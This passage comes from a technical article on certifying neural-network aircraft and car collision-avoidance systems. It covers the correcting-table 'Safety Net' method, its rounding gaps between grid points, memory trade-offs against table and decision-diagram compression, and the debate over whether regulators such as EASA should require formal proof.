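4. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and consults the correcting table first. It uses the network only if the correcting table has no entry for that point.
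5. The system therefore gives the specified advisory at every grid point, however good or bad the network is.

In the car example, the conclusion depends little on the network. The table covers distances d every 5 m and speeds v of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, and specifies braking wherever d ≤ v²/10. The network whose braking threshold is 31 cm too low disagrees with the table at two points, coasting instead of braking at 10 m/s and 10 m, and at 20 m/s and 40 m. Once the correcting table contains those two entries, the system matches the specification everywhere on the grid.

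Christensen and colleagues applied the method to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source imitations of ACAS X. They trained the networks to output only the winning advisory because this worked better than copying all the scores.

| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
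| Entries in the correcting table (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the whole system | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Compared with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, the horizontal system is almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. Both would fit into a flight computer with 512 MB of memory.

The method also satisfies EASA's objective on new inputs. The system rounds every state to a grid point that engineers have already checked, so the network never receives a new input and the gap between training and operation is zero. Christensen and colleagues argue that the same check meets EASA's objectives for testing the network against its requirements. Checking all 36 million vertical grid points would take about half an hour at the speed they measured on a desktop processor, so engineers could repeat the check after every retraining.

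The researchers made this mapping to EASA's objectives themselves, and it is not an approval. It also has a gap under Proposed Issue 03, which splits the objective on new inputs into two parts. The Safety Net meets the part that engineers check after training. The other part requires a bound in advance, and the bounds from learning theory are still too loose for large networks.

### What the Safety Net leaves open

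The agreement holds at the grid points, and rounding determines what happens between them. A car moving at 12.4 m/s needs 15.4 m to stop, so at 15.5 m from the obstacle it can still stop in time. The system has copied its specification perfectly, but it rounds this state to the grid point at 10 m/s and 15 m, where the table specifies coasting. A second later the car is 3.1 m away, and even with full braking it hits the obstacle at 11 m/s.

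Rounding can be just as coarse in the aircraft version. The horizontal grid divides the intruder's direction into 9-degree steps, so the rounded direction can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 9,000 ft away, an error that large shifts the assumed position by about 700 ft, more than the 500 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the grid, and contrast their method with implementations that interpolate the scores between grid points.

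The 2021 study did cover the space between grid points, but only for a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed both speeds, considered only encounters with no vertical separation left (τ = 0), and divided the remaining three variables into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verification tool checked whether every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. A fast method based on bounds ran first, and the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet checked the boxes it could not settle. Any box without a proof went into the correcting table. The two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. If these are shares of the boxes, the correcting tables held about 13,000 to 14,000 boxes.

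Extending that check to the full problem may be feasible. With 12 values for each of the two speeds, 10 values of τ and 5 previous advisories, there would be 7,200 slices and about 2.2 billion boxes. The HorizontalCAS proof needed more verifier queries than that, though its networks were small. But this would cover only the speeds on the grid. Covering the speeds in between would add two dimensions to each box, which would make tight bounds harder to obtain.

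The size comparison overstates how much memory the 2026 Safety Nets save, because the 4 GiB figure is for the full ACAS X table and the Safety Nets copy much smaller research tables. HorizontalCAS, for instance, has a single speed for each aircraft. The networks reproduce only the advisory the table selects, so a plain list with one byte per grid point could do the same job. That list would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact correcting table would reduce the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, which is less than the list.

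Exact compression without a network does better still. The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues store the winning advisories for nearly 90 million states in less than 3 MB, without errors. There is therefore little reason to add a network, and the extra certification work it requires, to a system that needs only the winning advisory at grid points.

A full-scale Safety Net could also be too large. Christensen and colleagues put the real ACAS Xu state space at about 1.2 billion grid points per network and caution that the sizes they report do not predict those of a certified product. If 40 such networks had the same error rate as the horizontal one, the correcting table would hold about 170 million entries. Even in the compact 13-byte format they propose for the horizontal table, those entries would take up over 2 GB.

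The guarantee obtained by discarding the scores does not carry over to the full ACAS Xu system, which needs them in flight to handle noisy sensors and several intruders.

Finally, a correct copy of the table is only as safe as the table itself. A Safety Net would reproduce the near mid-air collisions that the ACAS Xu table still allowed in simulation. It would also remove any differences that make a network safer than its table, which the closed-loop analysis suggested was the case for small drones. The argument shows that the software implements the logic, which is what DO-178C covers, but simulation and flight tests still have to show that the logic is good.

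### Rules outside aviation

Rules in other sectors rarely address learned collision avoidance directly. For cars, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems is ISO 26262. A summary of a draft specification from ISO/IEC (2025) lists it among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software, along with IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and EN 50128 for railways. Because these standards only recommend formal verification, manufacturers can rely on other evidence, and a proof that the code evaluates a network correctly would not cover the trained weights.

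Europe's space sector puts more weight on system architecture. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) gives guidelines for building and testing learned functions inside a "safety cage", a structure around the model that limits what it can do. Safety filters for drones use the same idea.

### Should regulators require a proof?

The argument for requiring proof is that random testing can't realistically show that failures are rare enough. Aviation authorities conventionally want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing this would take billions of runs without a failure after every retraining. Christensen and colleagues therefore argue that correctness has to be part of the design.

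Others would leave the choice of evidence to the developer. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of its guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, allows evidence from testing or from static analysis, which examines the model without running it. The properties on the FAA's list are mostly statistical. The committee behind ED-324 goes further and equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds (SAE International & EUROCAE).

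TCAS is a good argument for accepting evidence short of complete proof. It does not prevent every collision, but regulators accepted it because simulations and flight tests showed that it greatly reduces the risk. Requiring complete proof would have kept it out of service, and more people would probably have died. Proofs also cover only the properties that someone has managed to state. The ten open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks mostly concern easy situations, and the horizontal closed-loop proofs assume an intruder that flies almost straight.

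EASA is somewhere in between. Its project with Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability and robustness, but EASA notes that the report recommends no specific method or tool. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they often have different claims in mind. Where a network copies a table, an applicant can check whether the two agree at every grid point in hours or days, and so would struggle to justify a statistical estimate instead. Whether the table itself handles real pilots and noisy sensors well enough is a statistical question, and a proof about an idealised intruder can't replace the simulations.

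Run-time protection can avoid both, and it fits the existing standards better than a network does. For the car that decides once per second, the filter is a single rule, "brake unless d ≥ v + v²/10". Engineers can link that comparison to a requirement and test it under DO-178C. A filter for two manoeuvring aircraft is harder, because someone has to supply the safe set. If a network learns the safe set, the filter also consists of trained parameters and needs the same kind of evidence as the policy.

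Adding a filter would not automatically reduce the evidence needed for the policy. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. A manufacturer would presumably have to show in its safety assessment that the filter catches every dangerous command, including when the policy fails in an unexpected way.
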